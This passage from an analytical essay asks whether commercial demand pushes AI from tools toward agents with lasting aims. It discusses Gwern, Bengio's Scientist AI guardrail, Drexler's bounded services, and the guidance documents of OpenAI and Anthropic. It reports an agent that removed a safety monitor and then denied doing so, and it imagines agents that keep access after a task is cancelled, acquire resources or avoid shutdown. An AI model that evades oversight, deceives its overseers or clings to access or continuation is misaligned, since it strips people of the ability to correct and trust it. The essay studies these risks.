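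Gwern first replies on economic grounds that drivers want to arrive, and directions are only a substitute for arriving. Requiring a person to approve each action also slows the process down. If the person accounts for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, making everything else instantaneous can speed it up by a factor of at most $1/h$. Gwern gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay, so speeding up the rest can at most double its speed.

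In a more recent example, agents used by Anthropic's staff wait for a person 80 percent of the time. Infinitely fast agents would therefore make the sessions only 1.25 times as fast, while eliminating the waiting could make them up to five times as fast. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the same pattern across the economy. They predict that once AI does most cognitive work cheaply, the tasks that still need people will become bottlenecks, and the pressure to automate those tasks will rise.

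Long assignments strengthen Gwern's case. An investigation might take ten actions, each with two possible outcomes that affect what to do next. A tool that plans everything in advance has to cover 1,023 possible decisions, of which the person will use ten. The person could instead consult the tool after each action, but would then still be carrying out the investigation. Karnofsky's separation works much better for choosing a route than for finding out why a customer left.

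People also get worse at checking as AI gets better. Gwern reports that in "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, human players once added a great deal by choosing among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided who won, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People who trust a tool also stop checking its answers, so having a human in the loop does not guarantee safety.

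The chess example only partly applies to delegated work. Everyone knows the aim in chess is to win, so the human partner contributed moves and became redundant when the program's moves were better. A sales manager sets the aim, so better software can replace the manager's arithmetic but would still depend on the manager to decide whether a late report is worse than an incomplete one. The manager becomes redundant in that role only if the agent can predict such preferences well enough, or if nobody minds when it gets them wrong.

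Gwern also argues that an agent can never be worse than a tool, because it can always choose to only give advice, provided it has had enough experience to learn when not to act. That condition matters a lot for delegated work, because agents that break restrictions nobody told them about evidently haven't learned this. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, or even stop it in places.

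### Does freedom to act make AI smarter?

Gwern's second reply to Karnofsky is that agents will be more intelligent as well as more convenient. A medical trial that can stop early or move patients to the better treatment often yields more information from fewer people than a trial with a fixed plan. Similarly, a neural network that can choose which parts of its input to focus on, or which examples to learn from, tends to do better than one that can't. Gwern concludes that the best tool will probably be less capable than the best agent, perhaps much less.

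But most of these are choices inside a computation or a training run. A system that picks its own training examples doesn't need a bank account or the authority to send email. One of Gwern's own examples even suggests that a little freedom can go a long way. If customers join the shorter of two randomly chosen queues, instead of a single random queue, the longest wait falls dramatically, and considering a third or fourth queue adds little. (That result concerns the number of options and not how far a system's aims reach, so the parallel is loose.)

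Bengio and colleagues dispute the claim more directly. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has one component that generates theories to explain data and another that answers questions with probabilities. They argue that these probabilities are enough to design good experiments, so there is no need to train an agent to pursue discoveries.

The lost customer can illustrate how that could work. Say there are two possible explanations, price and poor service, and each has a 50 percent chance of being right. The firm can ask the customer one yes-or-no question. The chance of a "yes" to question A is 90 percent if price was the cause and 10 percent if service was. For question B the chances are 60 and 40 percent. The expected information from each is $1 - H(p)$, where

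$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Question A yields about 0.53 bits and question B about 0.03, so the firm should ask question A. The calculation ranks the questions, but nothing in the system is trying to get an answer. A person or a separate agent still has to contact the customer.

A forecast can influence events even if the system never acts. If the AI predicts that a region's sales will collapse, the firm may cut the region's budget and cause the collapse. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. Their paper is a research plan, however. Even if the plan worked, the commercial case for agents would remain, because someone else would still have to act on the Scientist AI's predictions.

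Developers have gone in the direction Gwern predicted. Bengio and colleagues write that the leading companies increasingly focus on agents that can plan and act across almost every kind of task. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the obvious explanation that agents make business sense and users want them. Karnofsky's tools are therefore no longer a realistic default, at least for coding. Yet Claude Code users have given up approving every action much more readily than deciding what to do.

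### Bounded judgment and lasting aims

None of this pressure requires an agent to have goals that last beyond the assignment. An agent could respond to the missing region in very different ways, depending on how far its goal extends.

| What the agent's goal covers | What it might do about the missing region |
|---|---|
| The literal instruction | Stop, or leave the region out |
| The purpose of this month's report | Contact the region, then print a labelled estimate |
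| Sales reporting until further notice | Also set up a monthly reminder for every region |
| An aim of the agent's own, such as ever more complete data | Keep its access to regional databases after the manager cancels the report |

The manager would pay for the behaviour in the second row and often for that in the third. An agent working on the manager's behalf no longer has a reason to act once the manager says stop, but the agent in the fourth row has a lasting aim, and the order is an obstacle to it.

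Lasting goals also give an agent more reason to acquire resources. Suppose an agent can spend an hour getting permanent access to the regional databases, which would save ten minutes on each report. Getting access wastes 50 minutes if the agent's goal covers one report, but saves an hour if it covers twelve. Short goals make long preparations pointless, though an agent with a report due on Friday still has a reason to avoid a shutdown on Thursday.

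Buyers might move an AI system part of the way from the second row to the fourth by handing over open-ended responsibilities, such as running the whole reporting process. This is the most direct route from commercial demand, and it lengthens the agent's horizon. But it doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to resist the person who assigned the responsibility, because the firm would want to be able to change its mind.

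Training could have effects that no buyer asked for. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective, and engineers can't make them docile just by wishing. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list goal-directedness among the capabilities that might grow with the same scaling that improves coding. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways the resulting goals could be wrong. The developer may specify a goal that can be interpreted in unintended ways, or the AI may learn a different goal that produces the right behaviour in training but the wrong behaviour afterwards. They add that many different goals give an agent reasons to preserve itself and gain power.

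If that account of training is right, the demand for judgment indirectly pushes AI toward pursuing goals. Developers train agents on long, difficult tasks because customers want those tasks done, and the agents would acquire lasting aims as an unintended side effect. But the argument then depends on a claim about training, which someone could reject while accepting everything above about gaps and buyers.

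Assuming that capable planning systems become feasible by 2070, Carlsmith gave an 80 percent chance that there would be strong incentives to build them. Given those incentives, Carlsmith gave a 40 percent chance that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than ones which do but still look attractive enough to deploy. The chance of both is 32 percent. After several more premises, Carlsmith put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe at about 5 percent, and later raised it to more than 10. These figures are one person's judgment, but they show that someone can expect strong incentives to build planning systems and still think it less likely than not that avoiding unintended power-seeking would be much harder.

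Reported incidents seldom show whether an agent was only trying to finish its task or had a more lasting aim. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The agent might have done that because the monitor stood in the way of a single task or because it had a lasting aim of avoiding supervision, and either would be alarming. To tell the two apart, a researcher could cancel assignments halfway through, leave the agent's access open, and see whether it goes on working or tries to keep the access.

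### Dividing work among bounded systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that highly capable AI could take the form of many services, each producing a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. No single system would then have to pursue a broad goal over years. For the lost customer, one service could collect the complaints, another estimate the likely causes, a third draft the findings and a fourth check them.

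This arrangement partly meets the demand for judgment, because each service can use judgment within its own task. Decisions that fall between tasks are harder to handle. If the complaints suggest that a competitor is bribing the customer's staff, somebody has to decide whether to continue, call a lawyer or drop the matter. The firm can leave that decision to a manager, which takes up the manager's time, or to a coordinating agent, which then needs a broader view of the firm's interests than any of the services has.

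Drexler doesn't claim that services make agents harmless or unlikely. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a forum post, quotes Drexler as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The post adds that anyone who can build safe components can probably use the same methods to build an unsafe agent. Another post, *Tools want to become agents*, argues that a capable planning tool would tend to recommend an agent. If someone asks it for the most effective plan within their resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let it act. The tool becomes an agent only if the person accepts this plan, but the person's competitors will probably get the same recommendation.

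In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a discussion of Karnofsky's essay, a contributor who defends tools suggests that a tool should use separate processes to choose its answer and how to present it, so that it never picks a presentation for its effect on the reader. The contributor concedes that each added requirement like this makes it less likely that almost all powerful AI will fit the description of a tool.

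Bengio and colleagues also accept that agents may be built anyway, and suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for them. It would estimate the probability of various harms from each action an agent proposes, and block the action if the risk exceeds a limit that people have set. In the sales office, an agent could try any means it thought of to find the missing figure, but the guardrail would stop it from opening the personnel files. This looks more compatible with what buyers want than a ban on agents, though the firm would still have to choose the limit. If the limit is too low, the guardrail would interrupt as often as an agent that asks about everything.

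### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The two companies' published guidance describes the kind of agent they say they are trying to build. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those, and users direct the model's work within both.

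Much of the new wording appears in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI writes there that a model which follows instructions only literally fails where its capabilities matter most, "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". That fairly describes an important gap, but OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because it would be replacing their judgment with its own.

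Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude deals with the same tension by telling Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". The companies differ more in what they want the model itself to value.

| Question | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| How should the model treat unstated wishes? | Consider what the user might think on reflection, without treating that forecast as the user's decision | Attend to the user's final goals and unstated standards, and respect their right to decide |
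| When should it ask? | When the user might not endorse the request on reflection, and otherwise as needed | When the request is genuinely ambiguous |
| What limits its unrequested actions? | It may warn or suggest, but must respect restrictions and human oversight | It needs stronger justification for actions nobody requested, and should avoid drastic steps |
| Should it have aims of its own? | Benefiting humanity is not a goal for it to pursue autonomously | It should care about people and the world, but put support for human oversight first |

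OpenAI uses the example of an angry email to show how far a model should act on unstated wishes. A user who asks for help sending one might regret it tomorrow. The model can say so and help the user reconsider, but if the user still wants to send the email, the model's forecast of regret doesn't count as the user's decision. Anthropic's example of pointing out extra software bugs without necessarily fixing them is similar. In both cases, the model uses its judgment to inform the person and leaves the larger choice to them.

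The table may make asking look like more of a fixed requirement than it is. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants the model to cover several readings of an ambiguous request where it can, which could make a question to the user unnecessary. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which of their actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask about those where appropriate. That fits the sales report quite well, because handling the missing region depends on such an assumption, while ordering the regions does not.

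The new Spec is stricter about unrequested actions in some respects and looser in others. OpenAI now tells the model not to get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step to someone else, and to support attempts to correct it or shut it down. But Mowshowitz points out that the principle on controlling side effects has moved from the highest level of authority to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. If a user told an agent to clean up a server and not worry about what breaks, the agent would put obedience ahead of caution, within OpenAI's other limits. Mowshowitz also reports a view that little will change, given what users could already do.

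The last row of the table is the most relevant to lasting aims. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which predates the reorganisation by seven months, treats benefiting humanity as the company's purpose, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. The 2025 edition of the Spec also barred models from adopting goals beyond those that follow from their instructions and the Spec. It specifically ruled out self-preservation, gathering resources and raising OpenAI's revenue as ends in themselves. For highly autonomous work, it called for an agreed scope with a time limit.

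Anthropic instead tries to give Claude good values that go beyond any one assignment, and explains its reasons at length in the hope that Claude will share them. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue, and thinks the contrast has grown. For example, OpenAI has removed a section telling the model to love humanity, which Mowshowitz considers a mistake.

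A model with no aims beyond its instructions may have little basis for deciding when neither those instructions nor the delegator's likely wishes settle what to do. A model that cares about the world may handle such cases better, but unlike the first, it may also have a reason to overrule the delegator. Anthropic's main protection against this is to have Claude prioritize support for human oversight over its other values during the current period of AI development. The constitution therefore gives Claude something like lasting values while limiting how it may act on them. This is a counterexample to the simple claim that a developer must choose between a bare instruction-follower and an agent free to pursue its own aims.

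### Commercial pressure behind the documents

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution describes Claude as central to the company's commercial success, and that success as central to its mission. It also says Claude should not value the company's success for its own sake. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* contains a similar commitment not to optimise for revenue. A company can therefore face heavy pressure to sell useful agents without giving them the goal of making money.

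Both companies reject literal instruction-following, as one would expect if customers dislike it. But a developer with no customers might also want judgment, because a literal agent can do harm, like the robot that knocks over the vase. OpenAI says models need to go beyond their specific instructions because they are becoming smarter and taking more consequential actions. A purely commercial motive and a purely protective one would lead the companies to write much of the same text.

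The limits in the guidance are somewhat more informative. Neither company advertises an agent that pursues projects nobody gave it, and both ask their agents to support human correction. If buyers rewarded independent aims as strongly as they reward good judgment, we would expect at least some of the guidance to allow them. The inference is weak because regulators and critics also read these documents, so companies have good reason to make them reassuring.

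Evidence about how models behave has to come from outside OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin reports, and Anthropic warns that Claude may depart from its constitution. Both companies treat the difference as something to measure. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the Spec. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and the company's own use.

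The constitution doesn't cover every model either. Anthropic says it wrote it for its general-access Claude models, and that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. The public documents could therefore be least informative about buyers with unusual requirements, who may want the most independence from an agent.
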